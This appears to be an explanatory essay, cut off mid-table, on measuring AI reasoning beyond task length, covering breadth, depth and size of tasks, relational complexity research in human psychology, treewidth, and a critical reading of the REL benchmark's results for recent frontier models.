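# Measuring reasoning capability in AI systems beyond task length

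## What makes a task hard besides its length?

The best-known measure of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time horizon, which rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take people. A system with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI companies now compete over their time-horizon scores, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

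Some short tasks are harder to think through than some long ones. A task can be hard because the solver has to consider many linked facts together, or take many steps where each depends on the last.

### Models, written reasoning and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Evaluators give the tasks to an AI system and count its successes. Most systems they test today are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains in simplified terms that developers train the predictor on a large computer, then use prompts and further training to draw out its latent abilities.

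Much of that further training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Evaluators measure the length of this written reasoning in reasoning tokens. A model that has written down a subtotal can read it back later, as a person does with scratch paper. OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", o1, in December 2024, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model had such training, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

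A model's written reasoning is incomplete, however. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged in December 2026 that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The number of tokens a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how many reasoning steps it took.

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. The scaffold shows the model its instructions and the state of its environment, such as a computer. The model reasons and chooses an action, such as running a program, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The cycle then repeats. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, the METR researcher David Rein said that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer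 tasks, within a limit of about 8 million tokens. The host, Daniel Filan, estimated that the limit was roughly six Bibles of text.

### Why evaluators wanted a single scale

Models do badly on a new benchmark, but developers improve them, and eventually the scores reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by errors in the benchmark. Evaluators call this saturation. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models' scores on one version of GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% to 85% between December 2024 and October 2025. Rein, who worked on GPQA, told AXRP that it was mostly saturated or close to it.

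Scores on a new, harder benchmark are not comparable with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no benchmark has questions both easy enough to register what GPT-2 (2019) could do and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Even within one benchmark, scores mostly just rank models. An August 2026 forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that a small gain in score might reflect a giant leap in ability, or the reverse, so scores alone cannot show how fast AI is progressing.

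Evaluators have tried several scales that might last longer. Pachocki favors perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. A general capability index instead combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one score. The two measures can rank systems differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts better than its o3, with a log perplexity of 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores higher on the index that Anthropic uses, 149 to 137. According to IT之家, Kaplan concluded that a safety limit based on perplexity alone would restrict GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

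METR measures tasks by human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete them. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The easiest kind, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took seconds, while one of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Because every task has a human time, tasks from quite different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The measure excludes the AI's own running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

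### Size, breadth and depth

Human time is one property of a task. Three others bear on how hard it is to reason through.

Size is the number of items a task contains: the numbers in a list, the files in a folder.

Breadth is the number of variables that a solver must consider together in a single reasoning step. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies a formal version of this idea, called relational complexity, from cognitive science to language models. It defines relational complexity as the smallest number of things that vary independently and that a solver must hold in mind at once, each in its own role, to carry out a reasoning step.

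Raven's Progressive Matrices illustrate how to count breadth. In these intelligence-test puzzles, the solver fills in the missing cell of a grid of shapes. In the simplest kind, the solver keeps one shape in mind and looks for its match, so the breadth is one. In the next kind, two known cells in a row or column determine the missing cell, so the breadth is two. In the hardest kind, the missing cell must satisfy the rules for both its row and its column at once. The solver has to combine two known cells from each, so the breadth is four.

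A task can be large but have little breadth. In one REL task, a model receives up to 50 molecules and must decide whether they all have the same chemical formula. The breadth stays at two however long the list is, because the model needs only the shared formula and the formula of the molecule it is checking.

A task's depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In METR's description of a typical multi-hour task, for example, someone debugs a complex system, and each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only given what they have already tried.

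### Three small tasks

A thousand unrelated sums like 7 + 8 would take a person more than an hour at four seconds each. But no step involves more than two numbers, and no sum depends on another, so a thousand people could finish them all in four seconds. METR does not count such work as long. It treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could trivially split them up. METR excludes the sums when it selects tasks, since they would count as long by completion time alone.

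One example of a deep task is to start with 27 and apply the same rule forty times: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The results run 82, 41, 124, 62 and so on, reaching 445 at the fortieth step. At six seconds a step, this takes about four minutes. The solver has to keep only one number in mind at a time. But each step needs the result of the one before it, so extra helpers are useless, and a mistake at step 12 will probably make all the later results wrong.

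The broad task is a puzzle on a five-by-five grid, where every row and every column must contain each of the letters A to E once. One empty square has A and B elsewhere in its row and C and D elsewhere in its column, and the other squares in that row and column are empty. The square must contain E, and most people will see this within seconds. All four letters are needed to work this out, because without the D, for instance, both D and E would fit.

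| Task | Human time | Size | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand unrelated sums | Over an hour | 1,000 sums | 2 | 1 |
| Forty-line calculation | About 4 minutes | 1 starting number | 1 | 40 |
| Letter puzzle | A few seconds | 4 letters | 4 | 1 |

Ranking the three by human time puts the sums far ahead, although they ask for the least reasoning.

The puzzle has a breadth of four only if the solver must take in all four letters in one step. Someone with a pencil could write out A to E and cross letters off one at a time, which turns one broad step into four narrow ones. A language model can do the same with written reasoning. Testing breadth therefore requires problems that a solver cannot easily break up this way, and they are harder to find than one might expect from this puzzle.

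### What human time mixes together

Real tasks combine these properties, and how much an agent does is a poor guide to the mixture. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything in the outside world, one by renaming an account and the other by sending a message to the wrong person. Failed attempts can also stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may reflect errors rather than depth. Agents on Vending-Bench, one of the benchmarks the paper discusses, can use more than 20 million tokens on a run of simple decisions. The paper concludes that no single step count defines a long task. It calls a task long-horizon when the outcome materially depends on keeping track of earlier results, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems.

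The time people need for a task also doesn't show how much knowledge it requires. In the AXRP interview, Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. People who can do each probably need about the same few minutes, but far fewer people can solve the equation, and in some sense it is harder. Rein agreed that the question was central to the method and explained that METR wants to factor expertise out because other benchmarks already test it. METR is more interested in something like the number of actions a task requires, an idea Rein called "mushy", and perhaps in agency in general. This is a narrower aim than measuring reasoning, and many readers of the chart have not noticed the difference.

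The kind of work also affects how hard a task is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of the company's internal agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Some of that gap may be due to differences in task length.

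In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its evaluations (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Designing a good evaluation takes judgment about what is worth measuring, and neither breadth nor depth obviously captures that.

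Two questions remain. Does a higher score on long tasks show that a system reasons better, or mainly that it can keep going without a fatal mistake? Can evaluators measure breadth and depth directly, by varying one while holding size and other factors fixed?

Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to predict when AI will do weeks or months of work unaided. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for this purpose, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. If the trend mostly tracks duration, forecasters may misjudge which work AI will be able to do next. Safety thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic plans to have stricter security and monitoring in place by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and METR's estimate of how close the company had come was based partly on models' test scores, as Rodriguez explains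 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

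## How many linked things can be considered at once, and when can they be taken one at a time?

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) set out the theory behind relational complexity, the formal measure of breadth, in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. They proposed that human reasoning is limited by the number of variables a person can relate in one step, not the number of items a person can remember, and put the limit at about four variables. In commentaries published alongside the paper, several other researchers doubted that anyone could apply the measure consistently.

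Mental arithmetic involves both processing and storage. Someone adding 79 and 86 first works out 9 + 6, which is processing because the answer depends on both numbers together. They then keep the 5 and the carried 1 for later, which is storage. The theory concerns how much a person can process in one step.

### Counting slots

A relation has slots for the things it relates. "Bigger than" has two, one for the larger thing and one for the smaller. To reason with the relation, a person has to bind each thing to its slot, because knowing that it involves a whale and a dolphin is not enough to know which is bigger. Relational complexity is the number of slots a person must bind in a single step.

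| Relation | Slots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 1 | Tom ran |
| Binary | 2 | A whale is bigger than a dolphin |
| Ternary | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Quaternary | 4 | 4/8 = 12/24 |

The answer counts as a slot here, so a sum like 3 + 2 is ternary, although the person doing it combines only two numbers. The thousand sums in the previous section had a breadth of two because that count left out the answers. The two counts differ by one, which matters when comparing estimates of the human limit.

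A new factor adds a variable to a relation when its effect depends on the other factors. Halford and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant. If only money matters, the choice relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to someone with plenty of money, the relation has three. If hunger also makes people spend freely, but only when they are not really poor, the relation has four.

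A task is as complex as its widest step, however many steps it has, assuming people use the least demanding strategy available to them.

### A worked example

Suppose Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. Is Ann taller than Cal?

Each comparison has two slots, but ordering all three people is a ternary inference because the solver has to fill three slots at once (tallest, middle and shortest). The first comparison alone leaves Ben in second or third place, and the second alone leaves him in first or second. Only the two together put him in the middle, with Ann above and Cal below. After that, the solver can forget Ben and compare Ann with Cal, which is binary.

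Halford and colleagues offer a general test of whether a relation needs all its slots. They split it into smaller relations and check whether joining these gives back the original. For example, a relation might hold three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. This relation is ternary as written, with slots for person, game and place, but two binary relations are enough. One records who played which game, and the other records where people played each game. Joining them on the game gives back exactly the three facts.

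Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list must then give both places for soccer, and joining the lists wrongly implies that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces falsehoods. The relation is now truly ternary, although the people, games and places haven't changed. The height problem can't be split correctly either.

In a 1986 experiment described by Halford and colleagues, Maybery, Bain and Halford tested whether joining the comparisons is the hard part. Adults read one comparison, signaled that they had taken it in, and then saw the next. Sometimes a tone sounded, and they had to say "beep" as quickly as possible. A slow response suggests that the main task is using much of a person's capacity. As the theory predicted, people responded most slowly while taking in the second comparison and joining it to the first.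 The slowdown did not appear when the two comparisons were unrelated, such as one about Tom and John and another about Peter and Stan.

### Chunking and segmentation

People understand many ideas that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explain this by chunking and segmentation.

Chunking means treating several things as one unit. Speed is distance divided by time, a ternary relation, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number. Physics students use speed as one variable in the definition of acceleration, and acceleration as one variable in the formula for force, so they never have to relate more than four variables in one step. But the single number doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time. To work out what happens to the speed if the same trip takes half the time, the driver has to consider distance and time separately again.

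Segmentation breaks a task into a series of narrower steps, as when schoolchildren add long numbers one column at a time. The solver must already know such a procedure or be able to invent one. One puzzle asks what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. The day before yesterday was two days ago, and five days after that is three days from now. If that is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, yet the puzzle is frustrating. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to the commentaries, Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue that planning is the hard part. The solver has to grasp the whole structure before seeing how to split it, so finding the steps can require considering more linked things at once than carrying them out.

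Someone who can neither chunk nor split a problem may solve a simpler one instead. A University of Queensland report (2005) warned that workers in high-technology industries might do this under time pressure, leaving out some aspect of the task and making the wrong decision.

### Where people reach their limit

The 1998 estimate of four rested mostly on studies of memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can handle about seven chunks at once, but later work lowered the figure. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. Halford and colleagues argued that chunks and variables are similar, since both are independent units of information, and concluded that people can relate about four variables. This inference is weak because they also insist that storing things differs from relating them.

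They also asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a drug works better in younger patients. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third factor, such as the dose. Ten people said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The most common answer, three-way, involves four variables (three factors and an outcome), which fits the theory, but participants were judging their own ability.

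In a later test of performance, *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005), people were asked to interpret graphs of interactions. This kind of problem is hard to segment because studying each factor separately doesn't give a correct interpretation. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. Their confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex, according to the University of Queensland.

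The researchers concluded that the limit is about four variables. If the outcome counts as a variable, as it did in 1998, a four-way interaction relates five. Either way, performance dropped when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four, and people were guessing when there were five.

### Varying breadth in a puzzle

Birney and Halford's Latin square task tests breadth and requires less statistical training. It works like the letter puzzle in the previous section, but with four shapes on a four-by-four grid. The solver works out which shape belongs in a marked cell.

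In a binary problem, each step uses only one row or one column. In an example from *Planning Following Stroke*, column 2 is missing only a green square, so the solver can fill it in. Row 1 then lacks only a pink cross, which is the answer. In a ternary problem, the solver has to combine a row with a column in the same step, and in a quaternary problem, several rows and columns.

This method counts rows and columns rather than shapes. Counted this way, the letter puzzle would be ternary, because the solver combines one row with one column. Counting the letters needed gives four instead. Both methods are reasonable, so a score of "four" on one test may not be equivalent to a score of "four" on another.

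*Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* reports accuracy at each level in two sets of recordings, one made with a brain scanner (fMRI) and the other with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Guessing among four shapes would give 25% accuracy.

| Problem | Accuracy, fMRI | Accuracy, EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 97% | 95% |
| Ternary | 87% | 81% |
| Quaternary | 66% | 56% |

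People also took longer on the wider problems. The grid was the same size throughout, so its size does not explain the decline. Puzzle difficulty in the two sets of recordings had a correlation of 0.95.

Speed may explain part of the decline. In *Increased cognitive complexity reveals abnormal brain network activity*, each puzzle appeared for only five seconds. A short display makes it harder to fill in cells one by one, but it also penalizes slow thinkers. More generally, Nelson Cowan noted in a commentary on the 1998 paper that an apparent limit on how much people can consider at once may come from how fast they work.

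The puzzles also let researchers vary the number of steps separately from complexity. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes one-step and two-step problems at all three levels of complexity. In a two-step problem, the solver has to remember the first result to get the second. An evaluator could compare a more complex one-step problem with a less complex two-step problem on the same grid.

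The most striking evidence for breadth came from patients with brain damage. In their commentary, Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak described giving people two to four statements about who was taller than whom and asking them to order the names by height. In the easier version, each statement continued from the last (Bob is taller than Fred, and Fred is taller than Sam), so the solver could add one name at a time to the end of the list. The harder version scrambled the statements, so the solver had to consider two comparisons together.

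Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, got more than 80% right on the easier version, even with five names. On the harder version they did no better than chance. Patients with damage to the temporal lobes scored above 80% on both, as did healthy people. The two versions had the same number of statements and names, so neither length nor size can explain the result. The researchers found the same pattern with puzzles like Raven's matrices, where the prefrontal patients failed when they had to combine two relations. The prefrontal patients did better than the temporal patients on several memory tests, so they were not worse at everything.

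Other results are less favorable. Birney's *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability* found that the Latin square task was an adequate measure, but that scores on different tests of relational complexity did not correlate consistently. They should correlate if the tests all measure one underlying capacity. Birney also notes that the scale only ranks problems by difficulty. A ternary problem is harder than a binary one, but nobody knows whether the step from two to three is as large as the step from three to four. *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, found that relational complexity affected performance on analogies less than the theory suggests. Differences in how efficiently people process information and control their attention may explain the results instead.

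### Why each extra slot costs so much

Halford and colleagues used artificial neural networks, computer models made of many simple connected units, to explain why the limit might be so low. Their model represents each thing in a relation, and the relation itself, as a list of numbers. The network needs one unit for every combination of one entry from each list. With lists of 16 numbers, a ternary relation needs 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 units. A quaternary relation needs 16 times as many, or 1,048,576.

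Two separate binary relations take much less computation to process than one quaternary relation, although both cases involve four slots. If ten things can fill each slot, the two binary relations have 100 possible combinations each, or 200 in all, while the quaternary relation has 10,000.

The limit need not be sharp. When the researchers deleted 93.75% of the units from the larger network, leaving it with as many as the smaller one, it could still reliably tell true facts from false ones. At higher complexities, networks with too few units performed progressively worse. The model shows how such a limit could arise, but not that human brains work this way.

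### Does breadth belong to the task or the solver?

The education researcher John Sweller argued in another commentary that what counts as one thing depends on the person. A problem about distance, speed and time involves more than three variables for a novice who still has to work out what the terms mean, but fewer than three for an expert who recognizes the type of problem and remembers the procedure. Similarly, chess experts recognize tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces and know good moves for each.

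Sweller also cited experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers gave people puzzles with the same logic but different cover stories, and some versions were 16 times as hard as others. Sweller concluded that nobody can determine a problem's relational complexity without knowing what the solver has already chunked.

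Halford, Wilson and Phillips largely agree in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*. They say the count of slots applies to the process a person uses, so two puzzles with the same logic can have different complexities. Researchers therefore need to establish how people do a task before counting its slots. They can also make chunking difficult by using new material, such as the heights of strangers. In some studies, researchers trained children until all had mastered the procedure and then varied only the complexity, which still had a large effect.

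This is a good defense of the theory, but it makes the measure harder to use. A task's relational complexity depends on the kind of solver and the method used. Psychologists can make reasonable guesses about how adults will solve a puzzle they haven't seen before. It is harder to know what method a language model is using, since its training data may have included similar puzzles and its written reasoning is incomplete.

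Juan Pascual-Leone, a developmental psychologist, raised a related objection. By Halford and colleagues' own count, the first move in a four-disc Tower of Hanoi relates eight variables, twice the supposed limit, yet people solve the puzzle. Under the theory, people manage this by chunking or segmenting the problem. Pascual-Leone called these "theoretical loopholes" because nothing in the theory limited when researchers could invoke them. The reply was that people cannot take information one piece at a time when the pieces interact, and that splitting a relation and rejoining it tests objectively whether they do. That test works for a short list of facts about tennis and soccer, but nobody could write out the full relation for a task like debugging a program.

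Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle thought the theory made reasoning look harder than it is. They argued in their commentary that it implies a child must relate eight things all at once to put them in order of size, which no adult can do, yet seven-year-olds can order eight things.

According to *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, putting things in order never requires considering more than three of them at once. If A is bigger than both B and C, the order could be ABC or ACB, and learning that B is bigger than C settles it. The task is easier still with real blocks, because the child can see the order so far instead of having to remember it. A child who has already put A next to B can add C after B by considering a single comparison.

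### When a running total is enough

The sum of a thousand numbers depends on every one of them, but a person can find it without considering them all at once. They can add the first two, add the third to the result, and carry on, using 999 easy steps. This works because the running total is a single number that summarizes all the numbers added so far, which the solver can then forget.

Segmentation replaced one very wide step with a long chain of narrow ones, but the sum does not need a long chain. Helpers could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The sum therefore has little depth as well as little breadth.

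Some problems cannot be summarized so easily. In another commentary, the economist W. Bentley MacLeod described a manager dividing resources among several activities. Suppose each activity's benefit and cost can each be high or low. Ten activities then have 4^10, or about a million, possible combinations. If resources are unlimited, the manager can ignore these combinations and make ten separate decisions. But if all ten activities share a fixed budget, spending more on one leaves less for the others, so the manager has to weigh them against each other.

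Even then, MacLeod's method partly separates the decisions. The manager sets a price for resources, works out how much each activity is worth at that price, and picks the best ones that fit the budget. The manager then repeats this at other prices and keeps the best result. Like the running total, the price condenses information about all the other activities into a single number. But the manager has to search for the right price, which makes the problem considerably harder than ten separate decisions.

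In principle, a solver can always consider fewer things at once by taking more steps. Suppose a rule assigns an arbitrary answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. No summary of the facts will help, but a solver could follow a flowchart that checks one fact at a time and reach the right answer after ten checks. However, someone must first build the flowchart, which needs 1,024 endpoints.

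Even within a single sentence, the right method can let a reader take linked things one at a time. Halford and colleagues use the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Most readers find it very hard because they have to work out all at once who saw whom, who met whom and who slept. The paper's appendix lists 18 ways to assign the three people to these roles. Knowing that the man did the seeing leaves six, knowing that he saw the girl leaves three, and knowing that the girl met the boy leaves one, in which the boy slept. Someone who works outward from the middle with a pencil can take these steps one at a time, but English speakers do not generally have such a strategy ready when they read the sentence.

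### Measuring how tangled a problem is

In computer science, treewidth measures how tangled a set of constraints is. Unlike relational complexity, it does not depend on who is solving the problem.

Suppose a school has to schedule ten exams over three days. Two exams clash if any student takes both, and clashing exams must be on different days. Each exam is a variable with three possible values, and each clash is a link between two variables.

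First, suppose the clashes form a chain, in which exam 1 clashes with exam 2, exam 2 with exam 3, and so on. The scheduler can list the nine combinations of days for exams 1 and 2 in a table and note which days for exam 2 leave a possible day for exam 1. After that, exam 1 no longer matters, and the scheduler can do the same with exams 2 and 3. The whole problem takes nine tables of nine entries, or 81 entries.

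Now suppose every exam clashes with every other. To remove exam 1 in the same way, the scheduler has to consider its day together with the days of all nine others, which takes a table with 3^10, or 59,049, entries.

Treewidth measures this difference. The scheduler removes the variables one by one. Removing a variable links all its remaining neighbors to one another, because the new table includes them all. For each order of removal, the scheduler notes the largest number of neighbors that any variable had when it was removed. The treewidth is the smallest such number that any order can achieve. It is 1 for the chain and 9 when all ten exams clash. With the best order, the largest table has 3^(treewidth + 1) entries.

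Treewidth depends on how the links are arranged, not only on how many there are. If one exam clashes with all nine others, and those nine do not clash with each other, the treewidth is still 1, because the scheduler can first remove the nine one at a time, and each has only one neighbor. If the ten exams form a ring, the treewidth is 2, and solving the problem takes eight tables of 27 entries each.

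Treewidth limits methods that work through tables of combinations, but other methods can do better. For instance, when all ten exams clash with one another, the scheduler does not need 59,049 entries to see that no timetable exists, because the exams would need ten different days and there are only three.

Adding variables can also make a problem easier to split into parts. Suppose ten numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, must add up to a multiple of three. This constraint links all ten numbers, so the treewidth is 9 and the table again has 59,049 entries. But a solver could add the numbers one at a time and record only the remainder after dividing by three. Each of the nine additions then relates three things: the old remainder, the next number and the new remainder. The solver therefore needs only nine tables of 27 entries, or 243 entries in all.

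A low treewidth therefore guarantees that a problem has a narrow solution, provided that each variable has only a few possible values. A problem with high treewidth may still have one, so someone designing a puzzle to test breadth can calculate its treewidth in advance but also has to check for shortcuts like the running remainder.

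## How many linked things can current AI systems consider at once?

Psychologists settled on about four for people, but researchers have not settled on a number for AI systems. The most direct attempt to measure it is REL, a benchmark of puzzles from algebra, biology and chemistry that vary in relational complexity, the number of linked things a solver must consider at once. In *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, Fesser, Ektefaie and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. Accuracy fell steeply as relational complexity rose, even when the number of items stayed the same.

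But REL often gives no credit for partly right answers, and many of its puzzles could be solved one piece at a time. Its scores therefore don't measure how many things the models could consider at once.

REL separates relational complexity from operand complexity, which is how hard it is to work out or handle the individual items being related. Adding two 20-digit numbers has the same relational complexity as adding 3 and 2, but more operand complexity. In one kind of 9-by-9 number puzzle, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 91% to 36% when the numbers grew from 5 digits to 20, although the rule stayed the same.

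### Number puzzles

REL's algebra tasks are Raven's matrices with numbers instead of shapes. The model has to find the rule itself and pick the missing number from eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. In an example from *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*, the first row is 723, 38, 761, the second is 152, 204, 356, and the third is 233, 279 and a blank. The last number in each row is the sum of the first two, so the answer is 512. In other puzzles of this type, some columns count as negative, and the model has to work out which.

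Some puzzles stack several grids, and the rule links numbers in three dimensions. The table gives each model's average accuracy across puzzles of different sizes.

| Rule | REL's complexity rating | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number in a row is the same | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each number is a fixed step from the last | 2 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Each row reorders the same numbers | Row length | 80% | 59% | 54% |
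| Row sum, with hidden signs | Row length | 28% | 24% | 17% |
| Sum of four numbers (layered) | 4 | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Sum of five numbers (layered) | 5 | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| Sum of neighbors (layered) | 6 | 11% | 12% | 11% |

The best evidence for REL's thesis comes from comparing grids of the same size. On 30-by-30 grids, accuracy was still about 91% when each number was a fixed step from the last. When each row reordered the same 30 numbers, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing. Both kinds of grid contain 900 numbers, so size alone can't explain the gap. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, scored 82% on the first kind and 14% on the second.

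However, a solver can do the reordering puzzle without considering many numbers at once, by checking the eight options one by one for the number that appears in another row but not in the incomplete one. REL rates this puzzle at 30 when the rows have 30 numbers, but it rates checking whether 50 molecules share a formula at only 2, because a solver can compare the molecules one at a time.

The row sum has the same problem, since a solver can keep a running total however long the row is. Finding the signs is harder. A 9-by-9 puzzle has eight unknown signs, which gives 256 possible combinations, and the right combination has to fit every row. A solver could still treat the rows as equations and eliminate one unknown at a time, which takes many steps, each fairly narrow. Only GPT-5.2 beat guessing at this size, with 21%, and all three models failed on larger grids. The failures could reflect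 a limit on breadth, too few steps, or mistakes along the way.

### Finding the rule

In the layered puzzles, the rule is much harder to find than to apply. One example starts with this layer:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |

The missing number is at the bottom right of the next layer. Each number in that layer is the sum of four numbers in the previous layer: the one in the same position and those to its left, above it and below it, with opposite edges joined. The answer is 9 + 7 + 9 + 5 = 30, which takes only three easy additions for someone who knows the rule.

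Models did better on larger puzzles of this kind. From the smallest puzzles to the largest, accuracy rose from 56–64% to 77–87% on the four-number sums and from 41–50% to 53–64% on the five-number sums, depending on the model. Larger puzzles don't require adding more numbers, but they include more examples of the rule. Some of the errors on small puzzles were therefore probably failures to find the rule, although testing a possible rule may itself require considering several linked things at once.

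The rules also differ in ways besides breadth. The published five-number example replaces each sum with its remainder after division by 11, but the four-number example does not. The paper's description of the five-number rule omits this step. Taking the remainder makes a sum harder to recognize, which could explain part of the drop between the two tasks.

The neighbor sum, which no model solved at any size, uses remainders too. The paper rates it at six, but the method in its appendix adds only four neighbors, all in the same layer. By that count, it is no broader than the four-number sums, which the models solved about 75% of the time.

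Fesser and colleagues also tested whether the models needed more tokens to reason. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 improved GPT-5.2's score on 9-by-9 row sums from 15.2% to 17.6%, or three more puzzles out of 125. The researchers concluded that a shortage of reasoning steps was not the main problem.

But even the higher limit is tiny compared with the roughly 8 million tokens METR allowed its agents. On the reordering puzzles, Claude sometimes cycled through several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude then almost always found the missing number. This looks more like an inefficient search than an inability to consider enough numbers together.

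### Finding species

In REL's main biology task, the model has to name exactly those species that have separately acquired the same stretch of DNA. A program generates a family tree and a DNA sequence for each species, then copies one stretch into several distant relatives. REL defines the task's complexity as the number of species to find.

The average score fell from 35% with four species to 1% with 25. The researchers used a statistical method called regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the scores. The number of species accounted for 24% of the explainable variation in Claude's scores, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next strongest factor accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively.

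A model gets credit only if the whole list is right. If it judged each species separately and was right 77% of the time, it would get all four right about 35% of the time (0.77^4) and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time (0.77^25). The models did better than that with 25 species.

A constant rate of 82% per species fits the average scores well from five species upward:

| Species to find | Average score | Expected at 82% per species |
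|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 37% |
| 10 | 13% | 14% |
| 15 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 3% | 2% |
| 25 | 1% | 1% |

If the models were reaching a limit on how many species they could consider together, the rate per species should have fallen as the number of species rose, but it did not. This check is rough, because the models could also lose credit for naming extra species, and mistakes about different species are probably not independent. Still, the biology scores alone do not show a limit on breadth.

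The scores also don't fall steadily, although the paper's abstract says performance degrades "consistently and monotonically". The average was 15% with two species and 30% with three, both lower than with four. Perhaps a stretch that only two species share is harder to notice.

Partial credit for lists that are partly right would help to settle whether the models fail because their working memory is full. Gemini often found some of the species but missed others, which scores the same as finding none. GPT-5.2 tended to pick species listed under higher numbers, regardless of their DNA. Claude often identified relevant species early on but later concluded that there was no shared stretch. The GPT-5.2 and Claude errors don't look much like the result of a full working memory.

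The researchers tried telling a model to find groups with matching DNA, check that they match consistently, check their distance on the tree, and then answer. This raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species, from 15% to 25% with ten and from 5% to 10% with 20, but made no difference with 25. They took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model could not keep track of many species in parallel. All-or-nothing scoring would also shrink the gains. If the model's success rate per species rose from 82% to 90%, its score would rise by about 20 points with four species but only about six with 25. The actual gains with ten or more species were smaller than this calculation predicts, though the scores are all multiples of five, which suggests that the researchers used only about 20 questions at each level.

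### Interacting mutations

A second biology task is more like the experiment in which people interpreted graphs of interactions. GPT-5.2 received a table showing how well a protein worked with every combination of two to six mutations, and had to identify which mutations changed each other's effects.

In an example with two mutations, a protein scores 2.40 with neither, 1.75 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 0.57 with both. If the effects added up, the score with both would be 2.40 − 0.65 − 1.15 = 0.60. This is close to 0.57, so the mutations act independently. REL ignores differences smaller than 12% of the table's range, but the example question doesn't mention this cutoff.

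| Mutations | GPT-5.2's accuracy, by protein dataset | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77–83% | 33% |
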